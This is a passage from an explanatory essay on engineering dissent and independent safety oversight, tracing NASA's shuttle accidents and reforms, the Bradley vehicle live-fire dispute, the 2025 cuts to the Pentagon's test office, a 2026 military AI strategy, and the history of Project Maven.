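NASA's booster managers challenged the data with some reason, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees and the engineers could not show a clear relationship with temperature. Thiokol's managers asked for a short break, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. The next morning a booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

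Roger Boisjoly and the other engineers had spoken plainly, through an official channel and in time. But the NASA managers on the call did not pass their argument to the officials with the authority to stop the launch. Contractors normally had to show that a rocket was safe, but that night the managers required the engineers to show that it would fail.

After McDonald and Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission investigating the accident, Thiokol pushed both men aside. Congress pressured Thiokol into reinstating McDonald, who then led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly left the company.

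The seals had leaked on earlier flights, and the shuttle had come back each time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that engineers and managers had therefore gradually come to treat leaks as normal, without knowingly breaking the rules. She called this the normalization of deviance and saw it again in the foam that destroyed *Columbia*, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) recounts.

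### Three requests for pictures of *Columbia*

*Columbia* lifted off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and managers had come to regard the damage as something to repair after landing. Photo analysts found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

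The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for those pictures. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site. Bob White, a manager at the main contractor, asked Lambert Austin, who managed shuttle integration at NASA. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his own engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

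Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department without first asking Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission. When Ham heard about it on January 22, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no, but she did not ask the team analyzing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The engineers then learned that managers would reconsider only if the need was "mandatory". They could not show this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and recalling the posters around NASA that told employees to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed a printout to a colleague but never sent the message. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011), he later explained that he did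 not want to jump the chain of command. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, had also heard about a possible request and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

Ham said later that nobody had told her they wanted the pictures. CBS News reported that Rocha apparently kept quiet at a key meeting and regretted it. The day before the cancellation, Ham had described NASA's earlier reasons for flying after a foam strike as "lousy", but she was thinking about the next mission. If foam counted as a safety threat, NASA would have to delay that flight and perhaps the launch of a space station section due on February 19, 2004. NASA headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

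On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and *Columbia* broke up over Texas. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, said it was unclear whether pictures from even the best spy satellites would have shown the damage, CBS News reported. But if managers had learned of the hole in the first week, NASA might have been able to rush the shuttle *Atlantis* into orbit before the crew's supplies ran out, according to a study NASA carried out for the board.

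### NASA compared with the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with Rickover's old program, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. In all three, the engineers in charge of technical requirements were independent of the managers in charge of cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle program controlled cost, schedule, safety and waivers of its own requirements. The board counted 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

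NASA's programs paid for the services of its safety offices, so safety engineers' jobs depended on the projects they checked. One division chief in Houston held several overlapping roles and was expected to independently assess his own work. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that the safety staff in the meetings about *Columbia* had been "largely silent".

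NASA had heard much of this before. After *Challenger*, the presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority or control of safety funding. Government auditors repeated the criticism in 1990, as did review teams in 1999 and 2002. NASA began studying the submarine Navy in August 2002, according to its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), and released its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), on SUBSAFE, less than four weeks before *Columbia*'s launch. Rickover's former program, meanwhile, had trained more than 5,000 of its people on the lessons of *Challenger*.

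The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA. By 2003 the Navy had 5,500 reactor-years of experience, much of it from many reactors of similar design, whereas the shuttle had flown 113 times and was still partly experimental. The board also reported that rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but differences between the rockets could explain much of that gap. The evidence about authority is stronger, because the board could trace how the shuttle program dismissed a specific warning when no independent engineers were in a position to object.

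The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers responsible for the safety requirements whose pay, budget and promotion would not depend on the project they judged. Only they could grant waivers. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, shuttle managers could not have decided on their own that the foam strike was routine.

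### Technical authority and formal dissent at NASA

NASA first built its technical authority around the chief engineer, then reorganized it under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005. In the version that lasted, engineering, safety and crew health each have a separate line of authority that runs alongside the project and up to headquarters. The people in these lines work with the project every day, but the project does not control their budgets. The project manager still makes most decisions, but can depart from a technical requirement only if the authority responsible for it agrees. Either side can take a dispute to a higher level.

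NASA also adopted formal dissent, a written objection that the organization must record, pass upward and answer. Under project rules that NASA revised in 2007, someone who loses an argument can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions and reasons, and present them to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as the administrator. Rocha thought that pressing his case would mean jumping the chain of command, but a formal dissent would have let him press it through that chain.

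### Two "no-go" votes on *Discovery*

The new approach faced a public test in June 2006, while NASA was still working out the details. The agency was preparing *Discovery* for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*. On the first of these flights, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off a wind deflector on the fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors, which left the "ice-frost ramps", lumps of foam over 37 metal brackets, as the worst foam hazard. A new ramp design failed in the wind tunnel, so managers decided to fly with the old one.

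The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, and computer models suggested pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. The piece that destroyed *Columbia* weighed 1.67 pounds. According to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which meant catastrophic damage was likely at some point over about 100 flights. No shuttle had flown with a hazard in that category before.

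*Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) reported that a safety panel at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the tank, also objected. The panel expected four pieces of foam to come off the ramps during the flight. It pointed out that the official limit of 0.08 pounds per piece was based on how the foam normally behaved, and that the shuttle might safely withstand only about a twentieth of that. A tank that met every requirement could therefore still destroy the shuttle.

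At the flight readiness review, which ended on June 17, O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go". Each wrote by hand on the certificate that he did not object to the flight, because the foam did not threaten the crew. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) issued two days later, they said the agency should redesign the ramps before flying but that they believed the crew could return safely. Griffin, who would have heard any appeal, was at the review and approved the launch.

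Griffin made a serious case. Foam could not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect the damage, attempt repairs or wait in the space station for a rescue. The White House planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and Griffin did not think NASA could finish the station by then without risking the vehicle. He acknowledged that another major accident would probably end the program. He said of his advisers, "I cannot possibly accept every recommendation", especially when they disagreed with one another. The weakest part of the plan was the rescue shuttle, which would have the same ramps. O'Connor admitted there would be no time to change them.

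NASA still launched, but the votes changed how it made the decision. In 2003, O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle's managers, and the concern never reached the administrator. In 2006, he put his objection on record, and the administrator had to answer it. The dispute also made everyone separate the risk of losing the shuttle from the risk of losing the crew. NASA could accept the risk to the shuttle only because it had prepared to save the crew, with supplies on the station for nine people and *Atlantis* ready as a rescue ship. The public learned before the launch who had objected and who had accepted the risk. Neither objector seems to have suffered for it. O'Connor remained safety chief until 2011, and Scolese served as acting administrator in 2009.

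O'Connor and Scolese's dissent had a definite limit, since they would accept a risk to the shuttle but not to the crew, and NASA did later redesign the ramps. Both facts weigh against comparing them to the official doubters in Hirschman's account of the Johnson White House, who voiced their doubts and changed nothing. A skeptic could still cite O'Connor's own statement that he had no intention of lying down in the "flame trench" under the launch pad to stop the flight. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary engineers, because O'Connor and Scolese were among the most senior people at NASA and neither used the appeal process.

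*Discovery* launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, but that was almost no evidence of who was right. If "probable" meant an even chance of one catastrophic strike in 100 flights, the risk on a single flight would be about 0.7 percent, so *Discovery* was more than 99 percent likely to return safely even if the pessimists were correct. Over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned, the total risk would be about 11 percent.

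### Starliner and the future of the reforms

In 2003 testimony reported by SpaceNews, Gehman warned Congress that cost and schedule pressure would return within a year or 18 months. He said that by then NASA should have a process for raising problems without relying on top managers to step in.

Boeing's Starliner capsule put NASA under that kind of pressure. It carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024 for a planned stay of one to two weeks, but several thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA had doubts and landed it empty that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. Those urging caution won the most important argument, and NASA's leaders at the time said they had applied the lessons of the shuttle accidents.

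A later investigation was much more critical. In February 2026, NASA published more than 300 pages of findings and classified the Starliner flight as a "Type A" mishap, the same category as *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). They also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct, as Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) reported. Boeing said it had since made significant cultural changes, in a response quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. Unprofessional conduct can lead to the kind of silence seen in 2003, because engineers who expect hostility have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

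The Navy's reforms have stronger legal protection than NASA's. When Rickover left, President Reagan signed an order giving the head of the program an eight-year term, and Congress later wrote the order into law. NASA's technical authority rests mainly on the agency's own rules, which an administrator can change. In July 2025, nearly 300 current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a protest against planned budget cuts that they presented as a formal dissent. They objected to changing technical authority for any reason other than safety, and warned that a culture of silence was undoing the lessons of *Columbia*. Because they opposed the cuts, the signers had an interest in making the danger sound serious. But many withheld their names, which suggests they did not trust NASA's dissent process to protect them.

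## The Bradley vehicle and the Pentagon's test office

In the 1980s Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons testers legal protection much like that of the Navy's reactor program. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had largely judged the weapons they wanted to buy. A 1983 law created a test office outside the services. Air Force colonel James Burton did much to bring about a 1986 law that required the services to fire real weapons at new combat vehicles before buying them in quantity. Burton was a maverick like Billy Mitchell, but he criticized a new machine that the Army's leaders championed.

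### Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley fighting vehicle, which carries infantry into battle beside tanks, has a 25-millimeter cannon, anti-tank missiles and a hull made largely of aluminum. The Army had wanted something like it since the 1960s and was buying thousands by the early 1980s. Burton worked in the office of the defense secretary, where he monitored Joint Live Fire, a new program for testing how American equipment stood up to Soviet weapons. He wanted the Army to fire at Bradleys carrying full loads of fuel and ammunition because he suspected that a hit would set off both while soldiers were inside.

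The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred to shoot at parts and armor samples first, then use computer models to estimate the damage to a whole vehicle. A loaded Bradley cost more than a million dollars, and if it blew up, engineers might not learn which part had failed first. Burton thought the laboratory was also protecting the vehicle. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accused the testers of filling fuel tanks with water, removing live ammunition and using Romanian rockets with weaker warheads than the Soviet ones. Many people know only his side because HBO turned the memoir into a comedy in 1998.

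The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supported an important part of the criticism. Its review of the first phase of tests, *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* (1986), concluded that the results gave no realistic picture of the Bradley's vulnerability or of likely casualties, and that the Army had set test conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. That November, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, added that, according to GAO, the Army had avoided shots that could have gone straight into the stored ammunition. But GAO did not dismiss the laboratory's methods, and in *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) it recommended judging the next phase by both live-fire results and the Army's computer models.

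Burton argued his case in memos to his superiors, and copies reached reporters and Congress. On January 28, 1986, the day *Challenger* broke up, he testified to a House subcommittee. General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, appeared on the Army's behalf, according to an Army summary reposted in *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023). Burton told Congress that the Army had picked the exact spots to hit in its tests, Stars and Stripes (1986) reported. He considered those tests acceptable but incomplete, and also wanted shots fired under simulated combat conditions. An Army spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Craig MacNab, replied, "We already know that if we fire at it randomly it will blow up."

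MacNab had a reasonable point about engineering, since a carefully aimed shot can show whether a particular liner or fire extinguisher works. But Burton wanted to know how often a hit in battle would kill the soldiers inside, which such a shot cannot show.

Burton's superiors tried to move him twice. In 1984 they proposed abolishing his post and sending him to Alaska, but members of Congress protested and he stayed. In 1986 the Air Force ordered him to a base in Ohio, and he retired instead. Officers change jobs every few years, so a transfer alone does not prove retaliation, but both attempts came while he was fighting the Army over the tests. The second removed him during the next phase of testing, which had begun in March 1986. The Army then suspended that phase over a disagreement with the Defense Department, as GAO reported in another *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) audit that November.

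### Changes to the vehicle, and the Army's reply

By 1990 the Army had made substantial changes to the Bradley. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists added armor, liners inside the turret to stop flying fragments, different storage for fuel and ammunition, changes to the automatic fire extinguishers and a 600-horsepower engine. Burton's campaign probably hastened some of these. Others had a separate cause. For example, the Army added armor against 30-millimeter shells because a newer Soviet infantry vehicle had a gun of that caliber. Burton had wanted to put most of the fuel and ammunition outside the troop compartment, but the Army did not go that far.

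The Army's broader reply was that the Bradley was not a tank. Any vehicle light and roomy enough to carry infantry cannot withstand a large anti-tank missile, so its crew must rely on speed, long-range weapons and accompanying tanks. The historian W. Blair Haworth, in a 1999 book on the Bradley, traced its awkward design to the Army's long uncertainty about what infantry in armored vehicles should do. On that view, honest tests would have revealed the compromise in the design but would not have resolved it.

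The 1991 Gulf War didn't settle the argument. The Army lost 20 Bradleys, 17 of them to American fire, and many of the vehicles it sent already had the improvements. Burton had the better case about the tests, and GAO confirmed it independently, but the evidence that the Bradley was a bad vehicle is much weaker.

### What the test office can and cannot do

The 1983 law created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Senator Warren's office (2026) recounts that the Senate had approved the idea 91 to 5, after failures such as M16 rifles that jammed in Vietnam. Under the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent. The president can remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director reports straight to the defense secretary, so no general or admiral can edit the findings.

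In November 1986 Congress added the live-fire law, which made Burton's main demand a requirement. Before a major vehicle or aircraft meant to protect its crew goes into full production, the military must fire at it with the weapons it is likely to face. The version tested must be configured for combat, with the fuel and explosives it would carry in battle, and testers must give priority to the danger to the people inside. DOT&E took over supervision of these tests in the 1990s.

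For a major weapon, the two laws now work together as follows:

1. The program goes on the director's oversight list. The director can add smaller programs.
2. The director reviews the plan for operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. These tests cannot begin until the director approves the plan in writing.
3. The service runs the tests, including live-fire shots where the law requires them.
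4. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
5. Only then may the Pentagon decide on full production. It can go ahead even if the report is damning.

The director can therefore stop a test but cannot veto a purchase. There is a good argument for this limit. In a war, a flawed weapon may be better than none, and testers are not responsible for what happens to troops who have to do without. A bad report can still end a program. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor test results, although the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. But the services can buy many weapons before full production is approved. By the time the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered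 nearly 1,000.

### The 2025 staff cut

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, ordering cuts to DOT&E. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

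Accounts differ on how many people worked in the office before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the total at 94. GAO later counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By GAO's count, the order removed about three-quarters of the civilian posts.

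The office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the recovery was uneven. Space and strategic warfare fell from 14 posts to 3, then rose to 9. Land warfare, which covers vehicles like the Bradley, fell from 19 to 4, then rose only to 5.

Meanwhile the oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after years of never falling below 237. Some programs left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to watch them. The remaining staff still had more to do, because the office went from about two programs per civilian post to nearly four.

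The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff have an obvious interest in the size of their office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed. But GAO itself concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight. The order had also halted a support contract, which disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

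The office lost seniority as well as staff. Hegseth's order eliminated senior deputies roughly equivalent in rank to two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Mid-level staff took on the deputies' duties in addition to their own. When a lower-ranking official sends an objection to an Army program office, a general can more easily ignore it.

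Hegseth's defenders argue that the services already have their own test agencies and that DOT&E duplicates some of their work. *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some former officials said the cut could get weapons to troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Hegseth described the trade openly in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops would less often lack what they need. But if testing misses a fault, the troops who use the weapon bear the risk.

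Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Capaccio reported in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that Ken Calvert, the Republican who oversees defense spending in the House, called it "surprising". Unnamed sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, that DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project, had helped trigger the order. If they are right, the office lost staff partly because it was doing its job. The order did lead to the closure of the unit that covered missile defense, but the office later rebuilt its space and strategic staff faster than most, which fits the sources' account less well.

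### Where the office stands in late 2026

Congress left the director's legal powers in place, and the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Appropriators added about $18 million to the White House's request for test activities. They also demanded a report on the cuts within 60 days, but the Pentagon had not delivered the report by May 2026.

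Amy Henninger became director on March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, so the office again has a Senate-confirmed leader. She told GAO's auditors that she was working to make the deputies' jobs supervisory, though at a lower rank than before.

On July 30 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security. In mid-August the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site and that anyone who knew their addresses could open them. That weakens the security explanation, since a foreign intelligence service could find the files more easily than an ordinary reader could.

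Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on August 12, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They noted that the law requires an unclassified annual report. The director can still write a critical report, but it is a weaker check if the public and most of Congress never see it.

The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. In September, POGO reported that the House and Senate were about to start reconciling their versions.

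### The AI strategy and the Barrier Removal Board

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Under the strategy, future contracts should let the military deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

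Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the "blockers" the board is to target, including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and the security approval that software needs before it runs on military networks. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The team that removes them works under the official in charge of research and engineering and can take disputes to the deputy secretary.

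Neither the board nor the deputy secretary can set aside a law, so what survives depends on where each rule comes from:

| Requirement | Source | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's approval of operational test plans for major programs | Statute | Nobody in the Pentagon |
| Live-fire tests before full production | Statute | The defense secretary, who must certify to Congress at an early stage that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
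| AI security rules in the fiscal 2026 defense act | Statute | Not the board |
| The Pentagon's own steps for approving software | Mostly department policy, under a legal duty to secure systems | The board can waive the steps but not the duty |
| Senior officials' review of certain autonomous weapons | Department directive | The board, on the strategy's terms |

The laws protect tests of tanks and aircraft much better than tests of AI. The live-fire law does not apply to language models because they have no crew compartment. The operational test law covers major programs and any others the director adds, but in 2019 Congress decided that software bought through a special fast route would not automatically count as a major program. Many AI tools will therefore get an independent operational test only if DOT&E chooses to oversee them, and it now has fewer than half its former civilian posts.

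The same gap exists for weapons in the Pentagon's "middle tier", a fast track for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO they feared the services could use the fast track to avoid tests.

Congress has begun to add rules specifically for AI. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the strategy alongside the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires AI security frameworks, assessment teams and protected environments for experimenting with AI. The board cannot waive these requirements, but they do not give an outside tester the director's power to delay a program.

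The board's supporters are trying to solve a real problem. If approval takes a year, the military may receive a model that its maker has already replaced twice, and a rule written for radios may not make a translation program any safer. Officers on Project Maven had already bent such rules informally, and an official waiver at least records who approved it. The risk is that the waiver comes from a board whose purpose is speed, whereas under SUBSAFE it would need the safety engineers' consent.

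Testing can also become faster without a waiver. In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's test policies. Many were meant to bring testers in early and have them check a system repeatedly as it develops. By August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13.

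## Project Maven: AI in the US military

Project Maven is the US military's best-known AI program. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines more than 150 streams of data, proposes targets and helps match them with weapons. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations, now has it, and US forces used it against Iran in 2026. Maven's first chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, worked by an informal rule that a project must follow the law but can set aside the department's own policies. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board later made a version of that rule official.

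Most of what the public knows about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* appeared in 2026. The Pentagon keeps the program's budget secret and has refused for years to release its records to reporters. Manson interviewed hundreds of people and spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises her neutrality but says that people in the program may sometimes have given her a curated view.

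### Cukor and Work

Cukor was an intelligence officer who had long been angry about his tools. In Afghanistan in 2001, he and a young Marine hauled a computer to Kandahar. It took up a seat on the helicopter, and he found it useful mainly as a heater. Ten years later he helped bring in software from Palantir, a data analysis company. The software once showed that US forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. He came to believe that the military had plenty of firepower but knew too little about where to aim it.

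His sponsor, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, was more worried about China. Manson recounts in an interview with The Wire China that Work told her he always saw AI as a step toward autonomy. He wanted software that could find targets and direct attacks on them, and drones and robots that could fight without a person steering them. Cukor suggested starting much smaller. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Work was impressed, approved the project and asked for working AI in the field by the end of 2017.

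Robert Work, Maven's sponsor, left the Pentagon that July. The armored trucks that Defense Secretary Gates had backed lost their priority after he left, but Maven continued without Work, probably in part because Cukor stayed until late 2021, far longer than most officers spend in one post.

Cukor closely fits the definition of a champion. Manson told The Wire China that Cukor was prepared to stake his career on the project, and The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* calls him "both insider and rebel". His staff turned his name into a verb. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson says that "getting Cukor-ed" meant having to work with his intensity, on his orders. People admired and feared him, and some of his fiercest critics were on his own team.

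Putting new software on military computers required a long series of security and process checks, and the team cut corners wherever it could. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor's instruction was "If it breaks the law, don't do it." Cukor was much less bothered about breaking policy.

One argument for Cukor's rule is that policies accumulate, and many of those that slowed Maven dated from before cloud computing. But many of the protections against a bad strike are also policies. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and many of the steps for checking a target come from military doctrine. The shortcuts Manson describes concerned access to computers, not decisions to fire. Still, the rule left Cukor largely free to decide which policies mattered.

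### Somalia

The team met Work's deadline by sending its first algorithms to a base at Baledogle, Somalia. It chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because the military services were resisting and someone on the team knew a commander there.

The special operations troops who received the software soon disconnected it. It processed each frame of video separately, so the marker on a truck or person flickered as the algorithm detected the object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked nearly everything. The software distracted analysts from the live feed they had to watch.

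Operators made one of the most effective objections to Maven by switching it off. They didn't need a committee's approval, and the Maven team had to respond or lose its users. The team sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with them on practical problems, such as whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob that might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, though more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that point.

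How bad that error rate is depends on how people use the detections. An analyst watching the same video can dismiss a false marker in a second or two, and a single correct one may save a soldier's life. The same rate would be disastrous if someone treated each marker as a target.

Cukor argued that the military had to use AI in war before it was reliable, because only then would the software improve and troops learn when to trust it. Later experience partly supports him. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. Testing on desert footage would not have revealed this, but the team could have learned it by running the software on live video without letting anyone act on the results. The team also had trouble saying how good the algorithms were, partly because nobody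 had measured how often human analysts made mistakes.

Sankar and Hart, who both work for Palantir, compare Cukor to Rickover in *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, because each man specified a new technology and got it built. The comparison is poor on safety, because Rickover demanded evidence before a reactor went to sea, while Cukor expected to gather much of it in combat.

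### The Google protest

Cukor's first choice was Google. He wanted its engineers to write detection algorithms and build what he imagined as a Google Earth for war, on which an officer could click a dot and get coordinates for a strike. Officials publicly denied that Maven had anything to do with targeting, but Manson found that its founders had intended it for targeting from the start, and that for several years they avoided the word even in internal discussions.

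Google employees learned of the Project Maven contract in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

The letter was mainly a moral objection to military work, so it only partly counts as safety dissent. But the signers had a more accurate view of where the project was heading than the official description gave. As with the disguised innovations Pierce described, secrecy about Maven's purpose protected it from people with good reason to question it.

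The protest reached people who could stop Google's work but not Maven itself. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The startup Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the military work. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied Maven. Cukor turned to Palantir for the map. Its engineers had doubted that AI would be much use to them, but he persuaded them, and they built the Maven Smart System.

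The protest therefore helped replace Google, whose staff had doubts, with a supplier whose chief executive, Alex Karp, later celebrated Cukor as the "founding father of AI targeting". But it also made Maven famous, deprived Cukor of the partner he most wanted, and led Google to make a public promise, which it dropped almost seven years later, in February 2025.

Several technology companies responded to such objections by creating separate units for government work, hiring veterans to staff them and letting other employees stay out. This respects people's consciences, but it also leaves the work to those least likely to object, much as the Nigerian railway in Hirschman's example lost its most demanding customers. In 2026, hundreds of Google employees, including some at its DeepMind laboratory, signed a new letter against classified military use of the company's AI.

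In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), former Pentagon adviser Jon Bateman observes that the companies now rule out far fewer military uses of their technology. Google once refused to support killing at all. In 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, was willing to support it and objected only to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

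### The complaints against Cukor

Cukor also faced repeated anonymous complaints. Sankar and Hart give the fullest account, though it relies heavily on Cukor's recollections and their company owes much of its military business to him. One five-page letter to his superior alleged that he kept bags of government money at home, awarded contracts illegally, ignored rank and was hiding a family of foreigners in his basement. He had sponsored foreign mathematicians to immigrate legally.

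An Army officer investigated and reported only that Cukor had failed to enforce rank. Navy criminal investigators then visited his modest house and found nothing incriminating. He could not be considered for promotion while the inquiries continued, and when he announced his retirement, his critics tried unsuccessfully to have him demoted. If this account is accurate, people used a channel meant for reporting wrongdoing to damage a leader they disliked. Anyone designing protections for dissenters has to consider that possibility.

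A more serious question was whether Cukor favored Palantir. He spent hours at its offices on Friday nights, and Manson thinks he always expected it to win the contest to build the map. He denies favoritism, never went to work for the company and now works at J.P. Morgan. Manson told Hendrix that, as far as she knows, no investigator upheld the accusation.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how Maven had supervised four contracts and a cooperative agreement, none of them directly with Palantir. It concluded that Maven had followed the rules but had not written down its procedures, which Maven corrected before the evaluation was published. Sankar and Hart treat the evaluation as clearing Cukor's name, but it did not examine how he chose companies. The inspector general's earlier evaluation of Maven, from 2019, is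 secret.

None of the allegations Sankar and Hart describe concerned the quality of Maven's detections. Investigators could apply written rules about contracts and rank to a colonel, while Maven's team was still working out how to measure an algorithm's accuracy. The Army officer sustained only one criticism, and the conduct behind it may have been good for safety. Cukor admitted that he had "some very strong captains" who would tell a colonel or general they were wrong. This would have helped most if the captains felt equally free to tell Cukor he was wrong.

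### Ukraine

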